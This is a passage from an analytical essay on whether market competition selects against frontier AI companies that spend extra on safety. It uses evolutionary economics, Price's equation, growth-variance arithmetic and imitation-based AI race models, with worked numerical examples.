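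Slow turnover is also a problem for this view. The growth gap is a yearly figure, while r is the disadvantage over one generation, which for five firms means five replacements. If one firm is replaced every two years, a generation lasts ten years. To match the replicator equation with a growth gap of 0.02, r must then be about e^(−0.2), or 0.82, and the careful type's chance of taking over is 12.9%. With one replacement a year, r is about 0.90 and the chance is 16.2%. The 19.2% figure fits a growth gap of 0.02 only if there are five replacements every year, which would be extremely fast.

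Thin margins make the difficulty worse. In the earlier example where rivals had a 10% profit margin, an extra cost of 2% of revenue produced a growth gap of 0.047. Over a ten-year generation, that gap lowers r to about 0.63 and the chance of a takeover to 6.3%, so selection is no longer weak even with only five firms.

However, these figures leave out luck between replacements. In the Moran process, chance enters only when one firm replaces another, but real firms also win and lose customers unpredictably in between. If slow turnover gives a growth gap more time to accumulate, it does the same for those random gains and losses.

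## The view that markets do not reward the lowest cost

People who cite Friedman and people who use the Moran process agree that the careful firm has a disadvantage, but disagree about whether luck can outweigh it. Some economists question whether this disadvantage exists. They accept that markets select among firms, but doubt that selection reliably favours the firm with the lowest costs or the highest profits.

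### Winter's question

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, set out the demanding conditions under which selection would leave only firms that behave like profit-maximisers. Some firm must already behave that way, since selection cannot favour a behaviour that no firm has tried. That firm must keep behaving that way long enough to benefit, and its profits must pay for expansion. The same behaviour must also remain the most profitable as the successful firms grow.

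Winter himself later doubted the last requirement. He and Richard Nelson warned, in a passage quoted in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), that the ranking of decision rules by profit "may not be invariant with respect to market conditions". The economist Tjalling Koopmans had already objected in 1957 that anyone who believes that firms maximise profit because of selection should build the theory on selection directly. Several economists have since done so, with results Friedman would not have expected.

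### Firms that maximise profit and firms that last

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm whose earnings vary randomly around a positive average. The firm adds its earnings to its capital, and the owner decides when to take money out. The firm fails if its capital runs out. Profit here means the expected present value of everything the owner and investors take out. A firm that never paid anything out would last longest, but its investors would get nothing.

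Each extra dollar kept in the firm is worth less than the one before, so above a certain level of capital the owner does better by taking the money. A profit-maximising owner therefore pays out nothing below that level and any excess above it, which means the firm's capital never exceeds the level. Whenever capital is at that level, a run of losses may wipe it out before it recovers. The firm faces this risk repeatedly, so it is certain to fail eventually.

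Suppose a firm earns $1 billion a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 billion, and its owners discount future money at 10% a year. The best policy for the owners is then to keep a cash reserve of up to about $5.7 billion and withdraw anything above that. A firm that starts with a full reserve and follows this policy is worth $10 billion to its owners and lasts about 28 years on average. If the owners instead withdraw a steady $800 million a year, the firm is worth only $6.4 billion to them, but it has a 44% chance of never failing.

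Dutta and Radner show that the most productive firms can often attract investors without maximising profit, because they can pay the going rate of return and still have a surplus. Their owners can use that surplus to make the firm more likely to survive. If new firms start every year, those that can last forever accumulate while the number of profit-maximisers levels off, so after a long time almost none of the surviving firms are profit-maximisers.

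This helps a careful firm less than it seems to, because firms last by keeping money that safety work would spend. If the firm in the example has revenue of $10 billion a year, an extra cost of 2% of revenue comes to $200 million. Its owners can keep the 44% chance of permanent survival by accepting $600 million a year instead of $800 million. If they insist on $800 million, the firm is sure to fail. The smaller payments are worth $4.8 billion, less than the $5.7 billion the firm started with, so only investors who cared about safety for its own sake would have founded it.

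The model fits frontier AI poorly in one respect, because these companies are raising tens of billions of dollars to expand and are still far from the point where more capital stops being worth having. The model also omits takeovers, and a firm with large reserves is an attractive takeover target. It omits price competition too, although preliminary work by Dutta and Radner suggested that price competition doesn't guarantee that profit-maximisers will succeed or that they will fail. They also describe a related model, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which survival-minded firms become the most numerous but the few remaining profit-maximisers hold most of the wealth. Holding most of the wealth is probably the better position at the frontier, where training a model costs so much.

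### Patient owners and mistaken investors

In the 2002 model by Blume and Easley, firms cannot raise outside money, and each owner chooses how much revenue to spend and how much to reinvest. A firm's survival depends on its return on investment multiplied by its owner's discount factor, the value the owner places today on a dollar next year. A patient owner reinvests more, which can make up for a lower return.

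In the earlier example with 10% margins, the careful firm grew by 24% a year and its rivals by 30%. If we treat these as returns on investment, and the rivals' owners value next year's dollar at 90 cents, the careful firm's owners must be modestly more patient, valuing it at a little over 94 cents, for their firm to keep up. However, the model assumes that every firm is too small to affect prices and that owners foresee future prices perfectly. Even under these assumptions, the firms' fortunes can cycle or follow a chaotic path instead of settling down if prices respond strongly enough to output.

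Once firms can raise outside money, their survival depends on which investors survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied investors who disagree about the future. If markets are complete, meaning that investors can trade against every risk, investors' survival depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, regardless of their willingness to take risks. Among equally patient investors, the market favours those who learn from evidence and whose initial assumptions did not rule out the truth.

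Suppose two equally patient investors bet with each other every year on whether a serious AI accident will happen. The true chance is 10%. One investor knows this, and the other believes it is 2%. Each bets to make their wealth grow as fast as possible on average, given their own belief. The mistaken investor's wealth relative to the other's rises about 9% in a year without an accident and falls by four-fifths in a year with one, so on average it halves about every eight years.

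But the mistaken investor looks better in nine years out of ten. There is a 35% chance that no accident happens for a decade, in which case that investor's relative wealth more than doubles. Anyone judging the two by their results would then conclude that worrying about accidents was a mistake.

Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete, selection for accurate beliefs can fail even in the long run. Overoptimistic investors may bid up an asset so far that better-informed investors sensibly choose to save less, which shrinks their share of the wealth. Blume and Easley later showed that even in complete markets, the conditions they had found necessary for an investor's survival were not sufficient.

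Markets for AI risk are incomplete. Investors cannot bet directly on most kinds of AI accident, and nobody could collect on a bet about the worst kinds. So even if a careful firm's backers are right about the danger, they may never make money from being right.

### Why variance slows growth

The mistaken investor loses because one large loss cancels many small gains. The same is true of a firm. If it grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 50% the next, its average growth is zero, but it ends up a quarter smaller than it began.

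A firm's long-run size therefore depends on its average logarithmic growth. If its yearly growth factors follow the usual bell curve when we take their logarithms, then:

average logarithmic growth = mean growth − σ²/2

Mean growth is the logarithm of the average growth factor, and σ, the growth noise, is the standard deviation of yearly logarithmic growth. The more a firm's growth varies, the larger its loss from the second term.

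Suppose a careful firm has lower mean growth than its rival because of its safety costs, but its growth is steadier. Both firms start at size 1.

| | Careful, steadier firm | Careless, more erratic firm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Growth noise (σ) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average logarithmic growth | 0.155 | 0.12 |
| Average size after ten years | 16.4 | 20.1 |
| Median size after ten years | 4.7 | 3.3 |

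The careless firm has the larger average size only because of a few enormous successes. In the median case, the careful firm is about 40% larger, and its lead grows over time. Our earlier growth gap of 0.02 was a difference in logarithmic growth, so we were in effect assuming that safety spending did not change how much a firm's growth varied. In this example, the gap is instead 0.035 in the careful firm's favour.

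This advantage takes a long time to become reliable. If the two firms' good and bad years are independent, the careful firm has a 56% chance of being ahead after ten years and a 67% chance after a century. Reaching 95% would take more than 1,300 years. Against four erratic rivals, the careful firm has a 22% chance of being the largest of the five after ten years, barely above the 20% expected by luck, but only a 13% chance of being the smallest. Steadiness therefore helps a firm stay among the leaders much more than it helps it become the leader.

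If σ is 0.6, a firm can offset a loss of 0.02 in mean growth by lowering σ to 0.57. If σ is only 0.2, the firm would have to eliminate all its growth noise to offset the same loss. The argument is therefore strongest in a turbulent industry, such as AI.

This view is weaker when firms have outside investors. An investor who owns shares in many firms and regularly moves money from the winners to the losers can earn close to the mean growth rate, because the firms' swings partly cancel out. That investor may prefer the erratic firm and give it more capital after a bad year.

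Whether safety spending steadies a firm is an empirical question. It could prevent an accident that would drive away customers or lead to a ruinous lawsuit. If such an accident would halve the firm's size and has a 1% chance each year, preventing it adds about 0.007 to average logarithmic growth. The chance would have to be nearly 3% a year to offset a growth gap of 0.02. The careful firm's extra spending mostly protects outsiders, so the firm gains only if courts, regulators or customers would otherwise have made it pay for outsiders' losses. Safety work can also make revenue less steady, for example when a failed test delays an important model by several months.

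### Harming a rival

With only a few competitors, a firm can also get ahead by making its rivals worse off. This "spiteful" behaviour explains Schaffer's result, mentioned earlier, that profit-maximisers are not always the best survivors. Schaffer's *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* describes the same behaviour in evolution generally. In a finite population, a strategy must take account of competitors' payoffs as well as its own to resist invasion by others.

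Suppose two firms sell the same service, and the price is $100 minus the total number of units they sell. The careless firm's costs are $10 a unit, and the careful firm's are $10.80. If each sells 30 units, which is roughly the most profitable amount for each given what the other sells, the price is $40. The careful firm earns $876 and the careless firm earns $900.

If the careful firm now raises its output to 45 units, the price falls to $25. Its profit falls by $237, to $639, while its rival's falls by half, to $450. The careful firm is then the more profitable of the two despite its higher costs. This would not work in a market with a thousand small firms, because no single firm's output could move the price much.

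But the rival can do the same. If both firms sell 45 units, the price falls to $10, so the careless firm breaks even and the careful one loses $36. When both firms act out of spite, they create the conditions in which Enke's argument works and a small cost gap drives the costlier firm out of business.

Economists disagree about how likely that outcome is. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, showed that firms with equal costs end up at this competitive price if they imitate whichever firm is most successful. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that this result fails if costs differ even slightly, but in their experiments the competitive outcome still predicted behavior well. *Axelrod Meets Cournot* finds nearly the opposite for an economy in which some firms collude with those that cooperate and match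 those that don't. If there are enough of these firms, they tend to take over, and their high profits would easily cover a small safety cost.

Schaffer's argument also requires survival to depend on doing better than rivals. If a firm needs only to cover its costs, as in Alchian's version, harming a rival at its own expense only brings it closer to failure. Frontier AI is between these cases, because relative success matters when firms compete for the same investors and researchers, but a fast-growing market can support several firms at once.

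### When harsher selection keeps worse firms

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, found conditions in which longer and harsher competition does not leave better surviving firms. They simulated 50 firms, each with high (1) or low (0) skill. A firm's performance is its skill plus a luck term, which it draws once, on entry, and keeps for life. In every round, the worst-performing 10% leave and new firms replace them, half of them highly skilled.

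When luck follows a bell curve, the share of highly skilled firms keeps rising. When luck has a much longer tail, so that extreme values are common, the share rises at first, then falls back towards one half, so firms that have survived 100 rounds are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

This happens because the performance needed to survive keeps rising. With bell-curve luck, 87% of firms that perform above 2 are highly skilled, as are 98% of those above 4. With the long-tailed luck in the simulation, the share is 63% above 2, 57% above 4 and 53% above 10. Nearly all of a score of 10 comes from luck, so one more point for skill hardly matters. In the AI case, the careless firm is the "skilled" one because its costs are lower, and the same reasoning implies that this advantage hardly affects which firms survive at the very top.

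The market share of skilled firms also rises and then falls in another version where every firm survives. In that version, firms that perform above the market average grow by 10% a round and the others shrink by 10%.

*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes this process as "disfavoring the most skilled firms", which is a little too strong because the share of skilled firms returns to about what it is among new entrants. The long-term survivors are therefore roughly a random sample of entrants. Under these conditions, a careful firm would lose its handicap but not gain an advantage.

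The result also depends on luck persisting across rounds. When Denrell and colleagues gave firms new luck every round, the share of skilled firms kept rising, even with the long-tailed distribution. When luck accumulated, the share eventually fell only if selection was harsh enough, as when 35% of firms left each round. It never fell if firms had to meet a fixed standard rather than outperform one another.

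Some luck in frontier AI lasts. A company whose chatbot became popular early may keep many of its users for years, and the revenue helps pay for its next data centre. Technical leads are much less durable, since the top-ranked model can change within weeks. A 2% cost gap will have little effect if early popularity mostly determines which firms remain, but more if customers choose again every time a better model comes out.

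Selection acts on whole firms, and carefulness is only one of a firm's traits. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* notes that harmful traits can "hitchhike" on useful ones and become more common. If thousands of firms competed, both careful and careless firms would have every combination of other strengths, so the cost of carefulness would eventually affect which ones survived. But if there are only five, the one careful firm might also have the best researchers, perhaps partly because they prefer to work there, and its safety budget could grow every year along with the rest of the company.

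## The view that firms do not evolve, and the reply that they copy

The arguments so far all treat markets as evolving, though they disagree about the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this idea in a 2007 blog post, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He accepted that incompetent companies go bankrupt, so the companies we see are more competent than they would otherwise be. But he thought markets filter companies much as time filters stars. We are less likely to see a star that exploded soon after it formed, but this doesn't make later stars burn longer, because nothing copies the survivors' features onto them.

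### Price's equation

To find out how much selection there is, Yudkowsky used an equation named after the geneticist George Price. In its simplest form, the average of a trait changes by the covariance between that trait and relative fitness. Traits can also change for other reasons, which requires a second term:

Δz̄ = Cov(v, z) + E(v × Δz)

Here z is how much of the trait a firm has, z̄ is the average across firms, and v is the firm's fitness divided by average fitness. Δz is the change in the trait within a firm, or between a firm and its offspring, and E means the average over all firms.

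Suppose one of five equal firms spends an extra 2% of its revenue on safety and the others spend nothing extra, so the average extra spending is 0.4%. If the careful firm's fitness is 2% lower than its rivals', the covariance term, which measures selection, is −0.0064 percentage points, and the average falls to 0.3936%. If the careful firm's managers also cut the extra budget from 2% of revenue to 1.5%, the second term, which measures change within firms, is −0.098 percentage points, about fifteen times the effect of selection.

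Yudkowsky stressed that the equation uses covariance, not correlation. In this example, carefulness is perfectly correlated with lower fitness, but selection is slow because fitness hardly varies between firms.

For small changes to add up, each generation must also resemble the one before. A company's character depends heavily on its leaders, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". If new firms keep only half of whatever made their parents differ from the industry norm, selection will never achieve more in total, however long it continues, than one generation of selection would with perfect inheritance.

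Companies have also had few generations. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. If a generation of frontier AI firms lasts ten years, as in one of our earlier examples, 768 generations would take more than 7,000 years.

Yudkowsky's conditions are therefore much stricter than Lewontin's three. Members of a population must replicate, and they must vary substantially in both their characteristics and how much they reproduce. Those characteristics must stay correlated with reproduction, and offspring must inherit them accurately. New members must frequently make up a significant fraction of the population, and all of this must continue for many generations. Frontier AI firms vary, but they hardly ever replicate, and their offspring can be quite unlike them. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety.

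### One round can be enough

However, Yudkowsky's list describes what evolution needs to build something complex, such as an eye. One commenter replied that a single step of selection could have "dramatic" results without building anything. The commenter imagined tiny self-copying robots with a circuit that stops the copying. If one robot's circuit breaks and its copies inherit the fault, the faulty robots will soon vastly outnumber the rest.

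Losing a safety budget is more like losing that circuit than like growing an eye, so most of Yudkowsky's conditions seem unnecessary here. But the faulty robots win in one step because they keep multiplying after the others have stopped. If a funding shortage gave each careless firm a 50% chance of survival and the careful firm a 49% chance, one round would barely favor the careless firms. For a small cost gap to matter, its effects must still build up over many rounds.

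### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich make a related objection to Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, depending on factors such as how accurately traits are copied and how much success is due to an individual's own features rather than accident. One of their marginal cases is a population, such as empires, whose members grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce. Firms fit this description well. Companies also borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent, and people choose which AI systems to develop and sell.

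Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection in an appendix, where he wrote that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will win, since dog breeders can select for obedience. Hendrycks also expects competition to override people's preferences. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can produce results nobody intended, but point out that flying became much safer in a competitive industry. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures that the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed.

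This is less reassuring for a careful AI firm than for an airline with good security. Passengers choose safe airlines because their own lives are at risk. The careful firm's customers have no such reason to choose it, because its extra spending mostly protects other people.

### Practices can spread without firms dying

The main reply to Yudkowsky, made by several readers under his post, is that firms do not need offspring because they can copy each other. One argued that companies pass on employees, business methods, documents and software, much of it in digital form. Another cited Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats business plans as what evolves. A third, though, doubted that people copy such plans accurately. In *The UFAI among us*, a discussion on the same forum, a commenter says that companies deliberately adopt more ideas than they inherit.

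If the population consists of practices, they reproduce when one firm copies another. A safety practice could disappear from the frontier within a few years while all five firms prospered. By our definition, its disappearance would still be selection, as long as firms copied some practices more than others because those practices did better.

### A race in which developers copy each other

The best-known model of this process for AI comes from Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. Pairs of developers race to dominate some field of AI, choosing in each round to be SAFE or UNSAFE. Safe developers pay a cost of 1 per round, while unsafe ones pay nothing and work 1.5 times as fast. The two share sales worth 4 in proportion to their speed, which gives these payoffs per round if nobody detects unsafe conduct:

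| | Opponent is SAFE | Opponent is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1 | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | 2.4 | 2 |

The first developer to finish also wins a prize of 10,000, and developers who finish together share it. In the short version of the race, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything. Some developers play a version of tit-for-tat that starts safe.

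The population contains 100 developers. From time to time, one of them compares its average payoff with that of another developer chosen at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

The difference is the other developer's payoff minus that of the developer deciding whether to copy it. If β is zero, the chance of copying is one half, whatever the payoffs. The larger β is, the more reliably developers copy whoever earns more. Han and colleagues mostly set β at 0.1.

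In a short race the prize matters far more than sales, so we can ignore sales and still find the main results. Let s be the speed of unsafe development. Two safe developers get half the prize each. Two unsafe ones do too, but they get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Everyone is therefore better off being safe if (1 − p)s < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from any safe opponent. Against one opponent of each type, a safe developer wins half a prize in total, while an unsafe one wins one and a half prizes multiplied by (1 − p)s. Safe conduct is therefore more likely than unsafe conduct to take over a large population only if 3(1 − p)s < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/(3s).

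When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe conduct spreads and developers are better off for it. Above 78%, safe conduct spreads. In between, all developers would be better off being safe, but imitation spreads unsafe conduct.

In a very long race, sales matter more than the distant prize, and safe conduct usually wins. Unsafe conduct then spreads only if setbacks and detection are both fairly unlikely.

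### The same model with five developers

We can apply the model to frontier AI by replacing the 100 developers with five. Suppose safe developers always earn slightly less, and β times the difference is 0.02. A safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one then switches 50.5% of the time, and an unsafe one switches the other way 49.5% of the time. Among 100 developers, a single safe one's strategy takes over with a probability of 0.32%, about a third of the 1% expected by chance alone. Among five, the probability is 19.2%, compared with 20% by chance, as in the Moran process.

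But Han and colleagues assumed a much larger disadvantage. In one of their examples of a short race, unsafe developers face a 60% risk of a setback and a 50% chance of detection in each round. With those payoffs and five developers, β times the difference is always more than 100 times 0.02. A lone safe developer's strategy takes over only about once in 120,000 attempts, even with so few competitors.

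This is partly because safety is so expensive in the model, where a safe developer facing another safe one spends half its revenue on it. But a cheap precaution can be just as damaging if it causes any delay. Suppose safety costs 2% of revenue and unsafe developers face no setbacks or detection. If both types work equally fast, a lone safe strategy has a 19.8% chance of taking over. If unsafe developers are 2% faster, that chance falls below one in a hundred billion, because they win the entire prize in every race against a safe one.

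So the number of firms matters much less than whether the winner takes everything. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Han and his co-authors acknowledge that models of AI development have largely assumed winner-take-all races, and that several AI products may coexist, each with its own uses and prices. If sales matter more than a final prize, the number of firms becomes important again. In a race of a million rounds with a 10% risk of a setback and no detection, a lone safe developer's strategy takes over about 15% of the time among five developers, but only about one time in a million among 100.

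A small population can also make things worse for safe developers. Because developers don't race against themselves, each one in an even mix meets its own type slightly less than half the time, and this matters more when there are few developers. With five developers in a short race, the risk of a setback must exceed 85%, rather than 78%, before safe conduct is more likely than unsafe conduct to take over.

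Han and colleagues also studied races among more than two developers. Unsafe conduct spreads under a wider range of conditions in these races, because one unsafe entrant is enough to beat all the safe ones. Under the payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a lone safe company in a five-way race loses 0.43 per round while each unsafe rival earns 0.86. But when language models played the game with three to five companies, adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often they chose to be unsafe.

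Later models add people who respond to what developers do. *Media and responsible AI governance* has separate populations of developers, users, regulators and commentators, each imitating only its own members. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users have five strategies, which differ in when they adopt a system and how often they check it. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) gave such roles to language models and found that developers and regulators behaved better when users trusted them fully than when trust was conditional. In all these models, the disadvantage of being safe depends on how other people react, so it could shrink or reverse.

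### Do firms copy what pays?

The model assumes that developers can see how well others are doing and tend to copy the more successful ones. Laboratory evidence for such copying is weak. Grujić and Lenaerts noted in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020) that researchers had found little or no evidence that players of repeated games copy more successful opponents. Lenaerts also co-authored the 2019 model with Han.

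Behaviour that looks like copying can have another cause. In the experiment described in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, more than 70% of players' choices matched those of their most successful neighbour. But there were only two choices, so many of the matches could have been chance. Simulated players who did copy their best neighbour also never produced the level of cooperation observed in the experiment. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* reports a similar figure of about 75% and notes that cheating was nearly always the most successful choice, so anyone who cheated appeared to be copying a winner, whatever their reason. Similarly, a firm that cuts its safety budget may seem to be imitating a successful careless rival when it has just run short of money.

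People seem to respond to what their rivals choose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played a version of the two-player race for money and chose to be unsafe 58% of the time. When a player had just been safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of the player now being unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, and it doesn't establish cause. It also concerns matching a rival's behaviour, which players may do out of fear or retaliation even if the rival is losing.

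When Domingos and Han fitted their evolutionary model to the players' choices, the best match had a β of only 0.01 and frequent random changes of strategy. With that β and the payoffs for a 60% maximum risk, but without the random changes, one always-safe player among four always-unsafe ones has about a 13% chance of taking over. With a β of 2, which they used as a reference point, the chance is practically zero. The result depends heavily on β, and we can learn little about its value for companies from an estimate based on individuals recruited online.

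A company would find it very hard to detect a small cost gap by watching its rivals. Suppose a careful firm grows more slowly than a careless one by 0.02 a year, and other causes make the yearly difference between their growth rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. An observer would need about 2,500 years of results before the average difference was twice its standard error. Even then, what works for one firm may not work for another. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* makes this point about players with different partners, and uses a model in which players revise their own strategies instead of copying each other.

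Firms also copy practices, including careful ones, before anyone knows whether they are profitable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. But useful practices can spread very slowly. One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control even by the late 1980s, half a century after its advocates began promoting it.

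### When copying is deliberate

Managers can see the cost of safety in their own accounts, so they don't have to infer it from their rivals' growth. If they learn that a competitor does without a certain test, they can work out what they would save by dropping it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the extreme case, in which firms choose whatever level of safety spending maximises their profit and so would not need to copy anyone.

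In the imitation model, deliberate decisions mean a higher β. The table below shows what happens when one of five firms is careful and firms that compare the two practices choose the careless one with a given probability.

| Chance that a comparison favours the careless practice | Chance that the careful practice takes over |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 50.5% | 19.2% |
| 60% | 7.6% |
| 75% | 0.8% |
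| 90% | 0.01% |

The extra cost could be 2% of revenue in every row. The rows differ in how consistently managers act on it. Chance protects a slightly costlier practice in a small market only if firms are nearly as likely to copy the costlier practice as the cheaper one. Competent managers who care only about profit would not copy that way.

However, managers usually know much more about what a safety measure costs than about what it brings in. A test may prevent a lawsuit or help attract researchers, but neither benefit appears in the accounts under safety. If managers disagree about these benefits, their decisions will look more random. If they overlook the benefits, they will cut safety work that would have paid for itself.

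Deliberate choice also lets firms make agreements, which ordinary imitation does not. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled developers who offer to be safe if their opponent promises the same. A penalty slows the development of anyone who breaks the promise, but not of those who refuse to make it. Where everyone would be better off being safe but imitation leads to unsafe conduct, these agreements produced more safe conduct than punishment alone. But developers who offer the promise still act unsafely until a rival agrees to it.

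## Whether to count firms, customers or money

With five balls in the urn, one for each firm, a 2% handicap hardly changes the careful firm's odds. But the five firms serve millions of customers, and those odds are far lower if the urn has a ball for each customer. Suppose a market has a million customers, a fifth of them with the careful firm, and that firm is 2% less likely to win each choice. By the Moran formula, its chance of ever serving the whole market is about one in 10 to the power of 7,019.

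Counting customers makes some sense because firms seem to grow and shrink mostly by winning and losing them. *Concentration, Market Power, and Misallocation*, which combined data on producers and consumers, found that a firm's market share depends mainly on how many customers it has, and much less on how much each one buys. But even with a million customers, luck averages out only if they come and go independently.

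### Customers who switch independently

Hickey (2023), in *Simple model of market share dynamics based on clients' firm-switching decisions*, modelled a market in which customers reconsider their choice of firm from time to time. In each step, one customer, picked at random, chooses a firm, which may be the one they already use. They choose firm i with probability:

pᵢ = (nᵢ^α + β) / K

Here nᵢ is the number of customers firm i already has, and K makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first parameter, α, determines how strongly size attracts customers. If α is 1, a firm with twice as many customers is twice as likely to win the next one (ignoring β). Size matters more if α is above 1, as in a social network that people join because their friends use it, and less if α is below 1.

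The second parameter, β, gives every firm some chance of being chosen regardless of its size, so it represents how easily newcomers can enter. When α is 1, a β of 0.1 means about 9% of choices ignore size, and a β of 0.001 means about 0.1% do.

Hickey simulated a market with 2,500 customers. Many small firms shared the market when α was 0.95, but one firm had most or nearly all of the customers when α was 1.05. The most realistic markets appeared when α was 1 and β was 0.001. In these markets, a few sizeable firms kept the same ranking for long periods before one overtook another. Raising β to 0.1 produced many small firms that frequently changed places.

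If β is zero, a firm that loses its last customer can never return, so one firm eventually serves everyone, purely by luck. In one run with α at 1, this took about 1,200 choices per customer. In three other runs, one firm had still not taken every customer after 2,000.

With those settings, the model is a Moran process in which the members are customers and no firm has an advantage. Market shares change only by luck, so we can use the model to measure how large those changes are. A firm with market share m gains or loses a customer in a fraction 2m(1 − m) of all choices. If it has 500 of the 2,500 customers and each customer chooses once a year, that happens about 800 times a year. The gains and losses mostly offset each other, so the typical net change over the year is √800, or about 28 customers, which is 5.7% of the firm's total.

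The typical change is 0.28% with a million customers and 0.03% with 100 million. A 2% yearly disadvantage would be hard to notice in the smallest of these markets but obvious in the other two. So if luck affects each customer separately, the objection to counting firms is correct.

### Luck that affects a whole firm

However, if a company's new model fails or a court orders it to withdraw a product, all its customers have a reason to leave at once. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) gives the example of Walmart. Doubling its number of supermarkets would not make its percentage swings smaller, because the new supermarkets would "inherit the Walmart shocks". The swings would get smaller if each supermarket's fortunes were independent of the others'.

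*Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment* (Danino and Shnerb, 2017) makes the same distinction for living populations. Luck that affects individuals separately changes a population of n by roughly √n, while a change in the environment that affects all of them changes it in proportion to n. A firm with 100 million customers might gain or lose about 10,000 through their separate decisions, but it would lose 10 million if a scandal drove away one in ten. The more customers a firm has, the more firm-wide luck outweighs luck with individual customers. *Asymmetric Variability* (2025) reaches the equivalent conclusion about ecological communities as they grow.

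We could count dollars instead of customers, but dollars from the same customer aren't independent of each other. *Compositional Growth Models* (2024) accounts for this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each part's share of the whole. One divided by the index is the effective number of independent parts. Suppose a million small customers provide half of an AI company's revenue and one large customer provides the other half. The index is then about 0.25, so the company effectively has four independent customers. If each customer's spending varied independently by 50% a year, the company's revenue would vary by 25%. With a million equal customers, it would vary by only 0.05%.

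Large companies grow much less steadily than they would if their parts fluctuated independently. Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, studied public companies in the United States. If companies consisted of independent parts of similar size, the growth of a company 100 times larger than another would be a tenth as volatile. On the trend they found, it is about 40% as volatile, and among the very largest companies volatility falls even more slowly with size.

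Large companies may be so volatile because a few parts make up most of each one. But Moran and colleagues found that models based on this idea predict too many extremely volatile companies. They concluded that nobody yet has a satisfactory explanation of what causes firms to grow. Shocks that hit whole firms would at least help explain why large companies are so volatile.

Evidence from Japan seems to suggest the opposite. *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* (Sutton, 2004) examined 45 narrowly defined industries, including beer and cash registers, over more than two decades. The percentage swings in a firm's market share were roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that share, as they would be if large firms were collections of independent parts. Hickey's simulated customers produce the same pattern, except for firms with very large shares.

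But this pattern shows only how the effect of luck varies with a firm's size, and it could arise however many parts the firm has. Hickey's model would produce it with either 2,500 or 100 million customers, though the swings would be 200 times larger with 2,500. In Sutton's model, the parts are products, each of which can get better or worse by chance. A frontier AI firm may sell many products, but most depend on the same few models, so it probably has very few independent parts.

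### The size ratio as a random walk

We can compare firm-wide luck with a small cost gap by tracking the logarithm of the ratio of the careful firm's size to a rival's. It is zero when the two firms are the same size and positive when the careful firm is larger. Each year it falls by the growth gap δ and also moves up or down by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the noise in the difference between the two firms' growth. If each firm's own growth noise is about 0.35 and the two are independent, σ is about 0.5.

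After T years, the growth gap has lowered the logarithm by δT. The random movements partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of only σ√T. If they follow a bell curve and the firms start level, the chance that the careful firm is ahead is:

P(ahead) = Φ(−δ√T / σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. With a growth gap of 0.02 and σ of 0.5, the logarithm after ten years averages −0.2, with a standard deviation of 1.58. The careful firm then has a 45% chance of being ahead.

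The effect of the gap grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows with the square root of time, so the gap eventually catches up. The two are equal when δT = σ√T, which gives:

T = (σ/δ)²

Even then, the careful firm still has a 16% chance of being ahead. The table uses a σ of 0.5 throughout.

| Growth gap (δ) | Chance of being ahead after 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years | Years until the gap equals the noise |
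|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 48% | 45% | 39% | 625 |
| 0.047 | 46% | 38% | 25% | 113 |
| 0.2 | 34% | 10% | 0.2% | 6 |

The 0.047 in the middle row is the growth gap from our earlier example, in which the extra cost was 2% of revenue and rivals had a 10% profit margin. The same extra cost would produce a gap of 0.2 only if the rivals' margin were about 2.5%.

The time in the last column is proportional to the square of σ/δ, so it is sensitive to both σ and δ. Halving σ from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the 625 years to about 156.

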